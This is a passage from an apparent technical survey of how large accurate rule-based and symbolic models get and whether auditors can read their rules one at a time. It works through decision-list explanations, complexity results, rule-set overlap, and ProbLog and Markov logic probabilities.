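On tabular data, accurate models often have hundreds of rules. Adilova, Kamp and colleagues (2023), in *Re-interpreting rules interpretability*, trained a decision tree to classify 1,700 foetal heart recordings as healthy, suspect or pathological. The tree has 109 rules with 818 literals in total. Each rule has 3 to 12 literals, and the 34 rules with five or fewer cover only 16% of the recordings, so a reader who began with these short rules would learn little about how the model classifies most cases. A tree trained to distinguish ten classes in the same recordings had 202 rules and 1,739 literals.

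Two other models in their study were larger. One was a tree that imitated a random forest on home-loan applications and had 384 rules. The other estimated the formation energy of alloys using RuleFit, a method that predicts a number by adding up weighted rules. It had 396 rules for 402 alloys, and most of the rules described a single alloy, so reading the model would be close to reading the data itself.

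Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, argues that we should expect accurate rule models to grow this large. He mainly discusses fuzzy rules, in which a condition such as "temperature is high" can hold to a degree, say 0.7. Each rule covers a small region of the possible inputs, so describing a relationship across all of them takes many rules. If every input can be low, medium or high, three inputs have 27 combinations and ten have 59,049. A rule can cover several combinations by leaving some inputs out, but Hüllermeier still expects the number of rules to grow exponentially, or nearly so, with the number of inputs. Fuzzy systems often add weights and a scheme for blending the rules' outputs, so a person who understands every rule may still not know what the system will do. Hüllermeier also says that decision trees are readable when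 small but often need hundreds of nodes to be accurate in real applications.

This is a short position paper without measurements. Adilova and colleagues' counts support the "hundreds", but exponential growth is closer to a worst case, because it occurs only when the answer depends on many inputs jointly. Rudin's rule list for the Florida arrest data, for instance, needed only three features.

Hüllermeier is much more favourable to rules that people write themselves, as the builders of early expert systems did. In his example from the textile industry, a specialist wrote eight rules for how strongly a dye colours polyester, given the temperature, time and dye concentration. Such a model is close to what its author has in mind, and it usually has few inputs. When a program learns the rules, the person becomes the model's consumer instead of its producer and loses both advantages. The reputation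 of expert-system rules for being understandable therefore doesn't automatically extend to learned rules.

Writing rules by hand has limits too. Hüllermeier calls it difficult and tedious, and says that the number of rules grows quickly with the number of inputs here as well. Tuning is hard because the rules, fuzzy sets and logical operators interact. Two of the eight dyeing rules even overlap. One predicts a high colour yield at medium temperature and high concentration, while the other predicts only a medium yield if the time is also short. A careful reader will spot this within minutes in a list of eight rules, but is much less likely to in a list of 384.

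### Millions of rules for knowledge graphs

Eiter and colleagues say that rule learners for knowledge graphs often produce millions of rules, more than any human expert can realistically review. Their figures imply about 6.2 million rules for FB15k-237, a standard test graph with 272,115 training facts about topics such as people, films and places. Reading one rule every ten seconds for forty hours a week would take more than eight years. However, the rules use only 237 relations, and a person could check what those relations' names mean in a few days.

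One source of the excess is that AnyBURL can put the names of individuals into its rules. *MPRM* (2025) gives an example, which in English reads roughly as follows:

```
IF  x acted in something with a person
AND Sandra Bullock is married to that person
THEN x is female
```

AnyBURL gave this rule a confidence of 0.833, an estimate that the rule is right five times out of six. A graph with thousands of people can yield a great many such rules, each true of a handful of cases.

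The number of rules also depends heavily on the learner. *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2023) reports 5,084,903 rules from AnyBURL for FB15k-237 and 983,546 from another learner, AMIE. Across the four graphs compared, AnyBURL had between 5 and 41 times as many rules as AMIE.

But a smaller rule set isn't necessarily clearer. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Symbolic Reasoning for Knowledge Base Completion* (2025) compared three learners on one knowledge base and scored the clarity of their rules using interpretability annotations. NeuralLP learned the fewest rules, 1,544, and scored highest, at 0.764. But RNNLogic, with 17,900 rules, scored 0.219, slightly lower than AnyBURL, which scored 0.305 with 116,938.

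Patil and colleagues' own method keeps far fewer rules. On UMLS, it matched AnyBURL's best result with 1,000 rules. It learns a joint probability distribution over which rules are active together and stores it in a *probabilistic circuit*, a network of sums and products. The circuit is also part of the model, but the count of 1,000 rules excludes it. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that learning the distribution from many samples helps accuracy but harms explainability.

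### Policies, small programs and world models

Large trees often come from neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which researchers distil into trees in the hope of making them readable. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, did this for a range of standard control tasks, allowing each tree up to 1,024 leaves. Six leaves were enough for CartPole, in which a cart must keep a pole upright by moving left or right, but the tree grew far larger when allowed to. Ringer and Tokic explain that the distillation method doesn't penalise unnecessary questions, so it can produce whole branches in which every leaf gives the same action. This makes the size of a distilled tree a poor guide to how complicated the behaviour is.

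Small trees also seem to suffice for controlling a building's heating. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) tested trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 questions. As the trees grew, their average daily reward approached that of the neural network they imitated.

Inductive logic programming usually produces tiny programs, like the one- and two-rule examples in Cropper and Dumančić's survey. These programs do a lot in little text, partly because they use predicates supplied as background knowledge. In the survey's quicksort task, for example, the learner already has a predicate that splits a list into smaller and larger elements, and anyone who audits the program has to understand that predicate too.

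It is less clear whether such learners can reliably find larger programs. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) tests a learner on random formulas with one to four rules of one to three literals each. The learner recovered 99.5% of the simplest formulas, which have a single rule with one literal, but only 24.0% of those with four rules of three literals, or twelve literals in total. Its predictions remained 85% to 100% accurate throughout, so a short, accurate rule set may still differ from the rules that generated the data.

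Symbolic world models written by language models are much longer. *PoE-World* (2025) presents a system that writes a model of an Atari game from less than a minute of gameplay. The paper tests the system on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge and reports programs of more than 4,000 lines. Each model combines many small programs by multiplying their probabilistic predictions. *One Life to Learn* (2025) uses the same general form, a weighted product of programs, for another game. A reader can study the small programs one at a time, but several of them may jointly determine what happens next.

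Four thousand lines is about eighty printed pages. A programmer could read that, but checking it would be a substantial job, and a 1980s video game is much simpler than the worlds that safety proposals need to model. The 4,000 lines also don't cover perception, because a separate object detector gives the model the positions of objects on the screen.

### How size grows

The number of rules doesn't simply grow with the amount of training data. For CoDEx-S, which has 32,888 training facts, Eiter and colleagues' figures imply about 1.2 million AnyBURL rules. CoDEx-L has almost 17 times as many facts and also comes to about 1.2 million. The most extreme case is Nations, a graph of relations between 14 countries, with only 1,592 training facts but an implied total of about 31 million rules. This is probably because the graph is dense. With 55 kinds of relation between 14 countries, it offers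 an enormous number of different paths for AnyBURL to turn into rules.

The size of the rule set also depends on running time, because AnyBURL keeps adding rules for as long as it runs. On most of the graphs, predictions stopped noticeably improving well before the end of an hour-long run, so a large part of the final rule set's size is due to how long the program ran.

The accuracy that users demand has a more regular effect. Logic-gate networks show it well because many researchers have tested them on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) lists three versions of an earlier design, TreeLogicNet:

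| Gates | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| 185,000 | 97.77% |
| 740,000 | 98.96% |
| 11.8 million | 99.33% |

Gaining the last third of a percentage point took sixteen times as many gates. Better training methods can greatly reduce the number of gates. The paper's own design reached 99.35% with 520,000 gates, and *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) reports reaching 98.14% with 12,000 by letting the network learn which gates to connect. At 1,000 gates, its accuracy was 92.83%. Even that network needs 1,000 logical operations on pixels with no individual meaning to do a task that most children can do.

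Rules learned from knowledge graphs show a similar pattern. On FB15k-237, a selected 1% of the rules puts the right answer among the top ten for 44.5% of queries, compared with 50.7% for the full set. The other 99%, roughly six million rules, add about six percentage points.

A smaller model can match the original network more closely than a larger one. The power-grid tree with 100 leaves chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test situations, while the forest with 190,628 nodes did so in only 63.3%. The paper suggests that the forest averaged over inconsistent training labels, whereas the small tree chose the most common action. Small models seem to suffice where a few situations account for most decisions, as on the power grid, or where the task has few inputs and few possible actions, as in CartPole.

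These are the main reported sizes side by side. A dash marks an entry with no comparable figure.

| Model and task | Year | Total size | Used for one prediction | Accuracy | Limit that researchers set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, foetal heart recordings, 3 classes | 2023 | 109 rules, 818 literals | 1 rule of 3 to 12 literals | – | – | Adilova and colleagues |
| RuleFit, energy of alloys | 2023 | 396 rules, 3,099 literals | Every rule that fires | – | – | Adilova and colleagues |
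| AMIE, FB15k-237 | 2023 | 983,546 rules | – | – | Rule length | *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion* |
| AnyBURL, FB15k-237 | 2026 | About 6.2 million rules | – | Right answer in top ten: 50.7% | One hour | Eiter and colleagues |
| AnyBURL, UMLS | 2025 | 20,000 rules | 58.5 rules on average | Right answer in top ten: 96.4% | Number of rules | Patil and colleagues |
| Rules with a probabilistic circuit, UMLS | 2025 | 1,000 rules plus the circuit | 25.8 rules on average | Right answer in top ten: 96.4% | Number of rules | Patil and colleagues |
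| Tree imitating a neural network, team of agents | 2026 | About 4,201 leaves per agent | At most 20 questions | – | Depth 20 | *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* |
| Tree imitating a neural network, power grid | 2026 | 100 leaves | At most 18 questions | Same action as the network: 78.3% | – | *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* |
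| Tree imitating a neural network, CartPole | 2026 | 6 leaves after pruning | At most 5 questions | Close to the network's reward | 1,024 leaves before pruning | Ringer and Tokic |
| ILP program, last element of a list | 2020 | 2 rules, 5 literals | One step per element | Exact | Form of the rules | Cropper and Dumančić |
| Logic-gate network, MNIST | 2026 | 520,000 gates | Generally all of them | 99.35% | Size of the network | *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* |
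| World model, Atari games | 2025 | Over 4,000 lines | – | – | – | *PoE-World* |

### Sizes that somebody chose

Several sizes in the table are limits that researchers set in advance, so they don't show how large the models would otherwise have become. In Ringer and Tokic's experiments, the trees for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, earned about half the reward of the networks they imitated. Ringer and Tokic think the limit of 1,024 leaves is probably the cause. If so, a tree that matched those networks would have to be larger by an unknown amount.

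Sometimes a model's size reflects the limit set on it. Siala and colleagues, for example, set the rule learner Boomer to stop at 100 rules, and their average model had 97. Other studies compare only models within set size limits. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) considered trees with settings from 4 to 128 nodes. This is a reasonable way to test how well small trees perform, but it can't show how large a tree a hard task needs.

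Rule counts are hard to reproduce when a time limit ends the learning. For the graph YAGO3-10, the 2023 comparison of AMIE and AnyBURL reports 6,692,784 AnyBURL rules after an hour of learning. Eiter and colleagues also ran AnyBURL for an hour, and their figures imply about 2.7 million. Differences in software version, hardware or filtering could explain the gap, and neither count is definitive.

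Limits on rule length are less conspicuous. *Rule2Text* (2025) used AMIE's default settings, which allow three atoms per rule, meaning two conditions and a conclusion. The resulting rules are short because AMIE did not search for longer ones. Relaxing the limit can be impractical. In *Knowledge Graph Embeddings in the Biomedical Domain* (2023), increasing AnyBURL's maximum rule length by one required prohibitive amounts of time, memory and storage. In the 2023 comparison, AMIE failed to finish within a day when it could use both longer rules and the names of individuals, so the researchers ran it once with each and merged the results.

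ILP has similar limits. *Learning large logic programs by going beyond entailment* (2020) allowed its system, Brute, to invent new predicates, but each could have at most two rules, with at most three variables and two conditions per rule. Each definition is easy to read by itself, but a large program has to define predicates in terms of other invented predicates, so it becomes hard to read because of deep nesting rather than long rules.

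A model that stops growing before it reaches its size limit is better evidence of the size a task requires than one that reaches the limit. Ringer and Tokic's trees for MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, never exceeded 340 leaves, even with 2,048 allowed. So an auditor who receives a 100-rule model from a learner with a limit of 100 should ask for another run with a limit of 200. If the new model has 200 rules and is noticeably more accurate, the limit determined the first model's size.

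## Checking whether the rules can be read one at a time

An auditor with a few hundred rules will probably want to judge them one at a time. That works only if each rule does the same thing inside the model as it appears to do by itself, which is often not the case. An example with three rules is enough to show why.

### What guarantees an answer

This is the four-input decision list from the first section:

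```
R1:  IF a AND b             THEN 1
R2:  ELSE IF c AND d        THEN 0
R3:  ELSE IF NOT a AND c    THEN 0
     ELSE                        1
```

For the input a=0, b=1, c=1, d=1, R2 fires and the answer is 0. The fact that c and d are both 1 isn't enough to explain this answer, because if a were also 1, R1 would fire first and the answer would be 1.

An abductive explanation, the smallest set of values that does guarantee it, has an exact definition. Write $f$ for the model and $v$ for the input in question. A set $X$ of features is *sufficient* for the answer $f(v)$ if

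$$\text{for every input } x: \quad \big(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X\big) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(v)$$

In words, any input that agrees with $v$ on the features in $X$ gets the same answer, whatever its other values are. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. Here is the search for one in the example:

1. Fix c=1 and d=1. Three of the four combinations of a and b give 0, but a=1, b=1 gives 1. The set is not sufficient.
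2. Fix a=0 as well. R1 can't fire now, so R2 always does. The set {a, c, d} is sufficient.
3. Try to drop d. If d=1, R2 fires and gives 0. If d=0, R2 doesn't fire but R3 does, and it also gives 0. The set {a, c} is still sufficient.
4. Try to drop a. With only c=1 fixed, a=1 and b=1 gives 1, so a has to stay.
5. Try to drop c. With only a=0 fixed, c=0 leads to the default, which is 1, so c has to stay too.

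The abductive explanation is therefore a=0 and c=1, which is also the condition of R3, a rule that the model never reached for this input. A reader who stopped at the rule that fired would have wrongly included d and omitted a.

"Smallest" in the definition means only that nothing can be removed from the explanation, so another explanation may be shorter. For a=1, b=1, c=0, d=0, R1 fires, and {a, b} is an abductive explanation of the answer 1. {c} alone is also an abductive explanation, because R2 and R3 can fire only when c=1 and everything else in the list gives 1.

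### What a reader can work out by hand

*No silver bullet* describes how a person might explain a prediction without a computer. For a decision tree, the person lists every feature on the path from the first question to the answer. For a decision list, the person lists the features of the rule that fired, then goes through the earlier rules that have a different answer and adds the first feature that stopped each one from firing. In the example, R2 contributes c and d, and R1 contributes a.

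Both methods always produce a sufficient set, but it often includes unnecessary features, like the d in {a, c, d}. For example, a tree might refuse a loan if the applicant has any of ten warning signs, and test for them one at a time. An applicant with only the tenth sign follows a path of ten tests, even though the tenth result alone guarantees refusal. *No silver bullet* cites a theorem that, for any number of features, some tree has a path that tests all of them when one would be enough.

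This also happens in small trees that a program has optimised. One of the paper's examples is a tree for tic-tac-toe positions, adapted from a 2019 study of optimal trees that Rudin co-wrote. For one position, the path tests five features, but two of them are enough to determine the tree's output. To confirm that by hand, a reader has to try all eight combinations of the other three.

Another example is a decision list with five rules and sixteen literals:

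```
IF NOT x1 AND NOT x2                         THEN 0
ELSE IF x1 AND x2 AND NOT x3                 THEN 1
ELSE IF x1 AND x2 AND x3 AND x4 AND x5       THEN 1
ELSE IF x1 AND x2 AND NOT x4                 THEN 1
ELSE IF x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5                 THEN 1
ELSE                                              0
```

The whole list is equivalent to "if x1 and x2 then 1, else 0". When all five inputs are 1, the third rule fires and seems to depend on all of them, but x1 and x2 are enough because rules two to five together cover every combination of the other three.

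Marques-Silva and Ignatiev measured how common this is, using trees from two learning programs, ITI and Interpretable AI, and decision lists from CN2, a classic rule learner. For every case in every dataset, they built the explanation a reader would find by hand and had a solver remove literals until it reached an abductive explanation. *No silver bullet* reports that in the worst dataset for each, the solver could remove an average of about 60% of the literals for the Interpretable AI trees and about 50% for the CN2 lists. ITI's trees did worse. Many datasets had some explanations with nothing to remove, but in some other explanations 80% or more of the literals were unnecessary.

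The 60% and 50% are averages for the datasets at the top of the range. They are not typical values, since the other datasets had less redundancy. The figure for lists may also be slightly too high, because the measured explanations seem to include a literal from every earlier rule, whereas the by-hand method would skip earlier rules with the same answer.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev examined another group's published decision tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, which has paths of 19 questions. They found that at least 10 of the 19 questions on one path were redundant. They worked by inspection because they had no machine-readable copy of the tree. Experts can evidently remove many redundant questions by hand, but inspection gave only a lower bound on the number here.

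### What would change the answer

People who get an unwelcome decision usually want to know what would have to be different. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set $Y$ of features such that changing them, and nothing else, can change the answer:

$$\text{for some input } x: \quad x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \notin Y, \;\text{ and }\; f(x) \neq f(v)$$

In the example, changing a to 1 makes R1 fire, and changing c to 0 leads to the default. Changing b, d, or both has no effect.

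Every abductive explanation, including {a, c}, must share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, changing the features in the contrastive explanation could change the answer while the features in the abductive one stayed fixed, which the guarantee rules out. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, states that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Programs use this relation to find all the explanations of both kinds.

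For decision lists, merely deciding whether the answer can change at all is *NP-complete*. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody has a method of finding solutions that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. The proof shows that decision lists can encode satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, which asks whether a collection of conditions can all be true at once. Take these three:

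```
Condition 1:   p OR q OR r
Condition 2:   NOT p OR q OR NOT r
Condition 3:   NOT q OR r OR s
```

A condition of this form fails only when all three of its parts are false, so one rule can detect the failure:

```
IF NOT p AND NOT q AND NOT r      THEN 0     (condition 1 fails)
ELSE IF p AND NOT q AND r         THEN 0     (condition 2 fails)
ELSE IF q AND NOT r AND NOT s     THEN 0     (condition 3 fails)
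ELSE                                   1     (all three hold)
```

Start with every input at 0. The first rule fires and the answer is 0. Some change of inputs produces a 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies all three conditions. Here q=1 and r=1 works, and a reader can find that in a minute. With thousands of conditions, a fast general method for changing the answer would also be a fast general method for satisfiability. (The published proof uses an additional input and a few more rules, but this is the core of it.)

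Each rule in that list has three literals, and anyone can run the list on a given input. The difficulty comes entirely from how the rules combine. This difficulty also directly affects safety arguments, because asking whether the answer can ever become 1 is the same as asking whether the model ever does the forbidden thing.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that finding an abductive explanation is also hard for decision lists, though solvers do it quickly on the kinds of lists people use in practice. Decision trees are easier. To find what would change a tree's answer, a program records which features would have to change to reach each leaf with a different answer, then discards any set that contains another. This is fast for a computer, but a person would have to keep track of an entry for every such leaf, and the distilled trees in the previous section had thousands.

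### Rules that contradict each other

A rule set has no order to track, but its rules can still mislead when read one at a time, because two rules with different answers can apply to the same input. Siala and colleagues call this *negative overlap*. In the previous section's bank example, one rule lends to homeowners with no missed payments and another refuses anyone bankrupt, so a bankrupt homeowner with no missed payments matches both. Read alone, the homeowner rule seems to mean that every homeowner with no missed payments gets a loan, but whether a bankrupt one does depends on a tie-breaking strategy that isn't in the rules. The bank's two lending rules also overlap, but this is harmless because they give the same answer.

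They also study two kinds of redundant literals. A literal is *locally redundant* if the rest of its own rule already implies it. In a rule that requires a salary and an age over 10, the age condition is redundant if only adults have salaries. A literal is *globally redundant* if dropping it would extend the rule only to cases that other rules with the same answer already cover. Suppose one rule grants a loan to all homeowners and another grants it to people who are not homeowners and earn over 30k. The second rule doesn't need "not homeowner", because the homeowners it excludes get the loan under the first rule.

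Siala and colleagues prove that if a rule set has no negative overlap and no redundant literals, the features in any rule that fires are an abductive explanation, so a reader can explain the answer by citing that rule. If the rule set has redundant literals but no negative overlap, a rule that fires still guarantees the answer but may contain more literals than necessary.

The running example can illustrate this. Treated as an unordered set, R1 and R2 conflict when all four inputs are 1. Adding "not b" to R2 removes the conflict without changing any of the model's answers:

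```
IF a AND b                  THEN 1
IF NOT b AND c AND d        THEN 0
IF NOT a AND c              THEN 0
DEFAULT                          1
```

For a=0, b=1, c=1, d=1, only the third rule now fires, and its condition is the explanation that previously took five steps to find.

The theorem covers only rules that test for exact values, such as "colour is blue", whereas most learned rules about numbers use thresholds. Suppose one rule predicts high risk for smokers over 50, and another predicts high risk for anyone over 60. Neither contains a redundant literal, but for a smoker of 63 the age alone guarantees the answer, so the first rule is not a minimal explanation. The proof also seems to overlook default answers. If the rules are "if a and b, then 1" and "if not a, then 0", with a default of 1, then a=1 is enough to guarantee 1, but the first rule also mentions b. In both examples, the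 first rule is still a correct reason for the answer, but not a minimal one.

Siala and colleagues then checked what ordinary learning programs produce. The trees came from scikit-learn, which builds them greedily, and Interpretable AI, which looks for an optimal tree. The rule sets came from Orange, a data-mining toolkit, and from Boomer. The last column covers only the models that have at least one globally redundant literal.

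| Learner | Average number of rules | Opposing pairs that overlap | Models with a globally redundant literal | Share of literals that are globally redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, classification trees | 35 | None, by construction | 175 of 196 | 33% |
| Interpretable AI, classification trees | 17 | None, by construction | 135 of 177 | 10% |
| Orange, rule sets | 175 | 50% | 13 of 127 | Under 1% |
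| Boomer, rule sets with at most 100 rules | 97 | 99% | 20 of 180 | Under 1% |

The analysis found a redundant literal in every scikit-learn tree it finished, but it ran out of time on the other 21. Trees never contradict themselves but contain many redundant literals, especially if the learner is greedy, whereas the rule sets have almost no redundant literals but contradict themselves very often. None of the four learners reliably produced models that meet both conditions of the theorem.

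If an Orange model's 175 rules divide almost evenly between two answers, there are 87 × 88 = 7,656 opposing pairs, and at a 50% overlap rate about 3,800 of them overlap. Checking every pair at ten seconds each would take a reader about 21 hours, and the reader would still have to determine which rule prevails in each overlapping pair.

Orange's rules are very short, with 2.3 literals on average, and this is part of the problem. Two rules are certain not to overlap only if they contradict each other somewhere, for instance if one requires b and the other requires "not b". Rules with two literals each will often test different features, and then some input can match both. The repair above made R2 longer for this reason. So a learner that aims for short rules, which people like, will tend to produce rules that people can't read one at a time.

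A further experiment fits this explanation. Anchors is a popular method that can explain any model's individual predictions by producing a rule for each. Siala and colleagues generated anchors for four kinds of model on three datasets, where the longest rules had 12 to 17 literals. They found conflicts in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, but in only 0.25% to 9.4% of opposing pairs. For a neural network that predicted income, there were still 3,212 conflicting pairs among 597 rules.

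Boomer's 99% deserves less weight than Orange's 50%. Boomer uses boosting, which combines many weak rules to reach an answer, so its rules are supposed to overlap, as Siala and colleagues point out. The average Boomer model also has 49 different rule outputs, which suggests that most of the "opposing" rules contribute different scores rather than opposite predictions. Still, no single Boomer rule guarantees the final answer. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) makes a similar complaint about RuleFit and other methods that add up rules. Often 10 to 20 rules fire on one case, some pushing the prediction up and others down, so a readable rule may have little to do with the final answer.

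Some of Orange's conflicts may also be impossible in practice. The researchers excluded contradictory inputs, such as a length that is both 17 and over 30, but their automatic procedure couldn't exclude consistent inputs that might never occur, such as a customer of this bank who is both bankrupt and a homeowner. Other researchers count overlap only on the available data. *Interpretable decision sets*, an influential 2016 proposal, did so, and *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) defines the overlap of two rules as the number of data points that satisfy both. This gives lower figures, but two rules with no overlap in the data can still conflict on a new input. For a safety argument about unusual situations, the logical definition is better, preferably with a domain expert specifying which inputs can occur.

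### The comparison with neural networks

All this makes rules look bad against an ideal of perfect readability. An auditor's real alternative is often a neural network, so the comparison with networks matters too. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, made it precise by asking how hard it is for a computer to answer the same question about different kinds of model. They considered models with yes-or-no inputs and compared decision trees (and a slightly more general kind of diagram) with multilayer neural networks:

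| Question | Decision trees | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | Fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of input values sufficient for the answer? | Fast | As hard as proving that an NP-complete problem has no solution |
| Does a sufficient set of at most k values exist? | NP-complete | Harder still, on standard assumptions |
| With some inputs fixed, how many of the possible inputs get the answer 1? | Fast | At least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP-complete problem |

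Trees do best in every row because a program can work through a tree from the end points upwards, and a network has no comparable structure. For the first question, the program records at each node the smallest number of changes that would lead from there to a different answer, and combines these numbers until it reaches the top.

The third row concerns finding an abductive explanation with the fewest values, which is hard. The earlier statement that explaining trees is easy refers to finding any abductive explanation of a tree's answer. A program can do this by starting with all the input values and dropping them one at a time, checking after each step that the rest are still sufficient.

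The hardness proof above fills in part of the table for decision lists, which Barceló and colleagues did not study. If k is the total number of inputs, the first question becomes whether the answer can change at all, which is NP-complete for lists. The second question is just as hard for lists as for networks, since an empty set is sufficient exactly when nothing can change the answer. A decision list is therefore in the same class as a neural network on these two questions, despite consisting of if-then rules. This is a reason to ask for a tree if there's a choice, or at least not to treat "rule-based" as one category.

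Worst-case results can mislead in both directions, as the study acknowledges. Solvers cope with the decision lists that people use, whereas Marques-Silva reports no visible progress since 2019 on computing plain abductive explanations for complex neural networks. So lists probably have a large practical advantage over networks that the complexity classes don't show. But "fast" means fast for a computer, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure captures what people find easy. They also note that the ranking of models can depend on the question. For instance, linear models do better than trees on the third row and worse on the fourth.

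### Whether readers need minimal explanations

Marques-Silva calls proposals to replace complex models with interpretable ones "largely discredited", which is much stronger than the results support. *No silver bullet*, which he co-wrote, is more moderate and says there are still important reasons to use interpretable models, one being that programs can explain them efficiently. The argument against these models also assumes that readers need explanations with nothing superfluous in them, which a defender of rule lists can reasonably doubt.

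A reader can predict an output by running the model, without an abductive explanation. A slightly long explanation of an output is often good enough. If a doctor is told that a patient is high-risk because of a, c and d, the explanation is true even if it is longer than necessary. Giving only "c and d" as the reason is worse, because the model doesn't classify every patient with c and d as high-risk, and the doctor may expect the same output for a patient who won't get it. Redundant literals only lengthen an explanation, so they are less serious than negative overlap and forgotten earlier rules, which make it wrong.

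The length of an explanation does matter in some audits, however. If the path behind a loan refusal includes a question about marital status, an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know whether the answer contributed to the refusal, and only a redundancy check can show this. Explanations can also grow too long to be useful. If the fiftieth rule of a list fires, the by-hand method can add a literal for each of the 49 rules before it.

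Another objection is that a guarantee covering every possible input is too strict. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) studies a relaxed version, which requires only that a random input with the given values gets the same answer with probability at least $\delta$. If all combinations of a and b are equally likely, "c and d" explains the running example at $\delta = 0.75$, since three of the four combinations give 0. If a and b are usually both 1, however, the explanation is usually wrong.

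The relaxation doesn't make the reader's work easier either. Arenas and colleagues prove that, for decision trees, a program can find a strict abductive explanation quickly, but no fast general method exists for finding a probabilistic one unless P = NP. Dropping values one at a time no longer works. In one of their examples, with a threshold of $\delta = 5/8$, removing any one of three values takes the probability below the threshold, but removing all three brings it back to exactly 5/8.

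Reading rules separately matters most when a domain expert has to confirm that a model matches the world. The expert needs to judge whether each rule is true, but the later rules in a decision list aren't complete claims on their own. A cardiologist who saw only the rule "exercises daily: low risk" from the first section would object that a 70-year-old smoker isn't low-risk just because he exercises. An earlier rule already covers him, so the model never applies this one to him. Every earlier rule with a different answer adds an exception like this, and the expert has to judge the rule with all of them included.

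Some lists avoid this. In Rudin's list for the Florida arrest data, all three rules predict arrest, and only the default predicts no arrest. The rules therefore can't contradict each other, their order doesn't matter, and a judge can assess each one separately as a complete claim. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's doubts about decision lists mostly don't apply to the arrest predictions of a list like this. To explain a prediction of no arrest, a reader has to check that all the rules fail, which is easy with three rules but would not be with three thousand. The list that encoded satisfiability also gives the same answer for every rule, and the hard question there was whether any input reaches the default.

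## Checking what the weights and probabilities mean

Many learned rules come with a number, like the 0.833 that AnyBURL gave its rule about Sandra Bullock. An auditor who accepts the wording of such a rule still has to know what the number measures in order to judge it. The auditor could check some of these numbers against records or with an expert, but others have no definite meaning until someone specifies all the other rules and the number of objects in the data.

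### How ProbLog gives an answer its probability

ProbLog, a language from KU Leuven in Belgium, adds a list of probabilistic facts to an ordinary logic program. Each fact is true with its stated probability, independently of the others. Choosing true or false for every fact produces one possible *world*, and the rules then derive whatever follows in that world. The probability of an answer is the total probability of the worlds in which it follows. *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) gives the definition in a form close to this, where $p_f$ is the probability of fact $f$:

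$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{\substack{\text{worlds where the} \\ \text{answer follows}}} \;\; \prod_{f \text{ true}} p_f \prod_{f \text{ false}} (1-p_f)$$

Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, use a burglar alarm as their example:

```
0.1 :: burglary.
0.2 :: earthquake.
0.7 :: hears_alarm(john).
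0.7 :: hears_alarm(mary).

alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
calls(X) :- alarm, hears_alarm(X).
```

Four facts give 16 worlds. The world with an earthquake, no burglary and two neighbours who hear the alarm has probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0882. John calls in six of the worlds, and the probabilities of those six add up to 0.196. With twenty facts there would be 1,048,576 worlds, so a reader could understand the definition and still be unable to apply it by hand.

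ProbLog also treats anything the rules can't derive as false. In this program the alarm never rings without a burglary or an earthquake, so a power surge that sets it off has probability zero. An auditor therefore has to look for missing causes as well as wrong numbers.

### One rule in two languages

Suppose a learner has noticed that ringing smoke alarms and fires go together, and has produced this ProbLog rule:

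```
0.3 :: fire :- alarm(A).
```

Each ringing alarm independently makes "fire" true with probability 0.3. A learner may well write the rule in this direction even though alarms don't cause fires. With $n$ ringing alarms, "fire" is false only if none of them makes it true, so "fire" is true with probability $1 - 0.7^n$.

*Markov logic*, which Richardson and Domingos (2006) introduced in *Markov logic networks*, attaches weights to logical formulas instead:

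```
0.5   alarm(A) implies fire
```

A weight can be any real number. Every world gets a score, which is the sum of the weights of all the formula instances that are true in it, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

$$P(\text{world}) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i \, n_i(\text{world})\Big)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of true instances of formula $i$, and $Z$ is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. If $n$ alarms are ringing, a world with a fire satisfies the formula for all of them and gets $\exp(0.5n)$. A world without a fire satisfies it for none of them and gets $\exp(0) = 1$. (Silent alarms satisfy the formula either way and cancel out.) So

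$$P(\text{fire}) = \frac{\exp(0.5n)}{\exp(0.5n) + 1} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-0.5n)}$$

The last column below adds a formula "no fire" with weight 3 and leaves the rule about alarms as it was.

| Ringing alarms | ProbLog, probability 0.3 | Markov logic, weight 0.5 | Markov logic, weight 0.5, plus "no fire" with weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
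| 10 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

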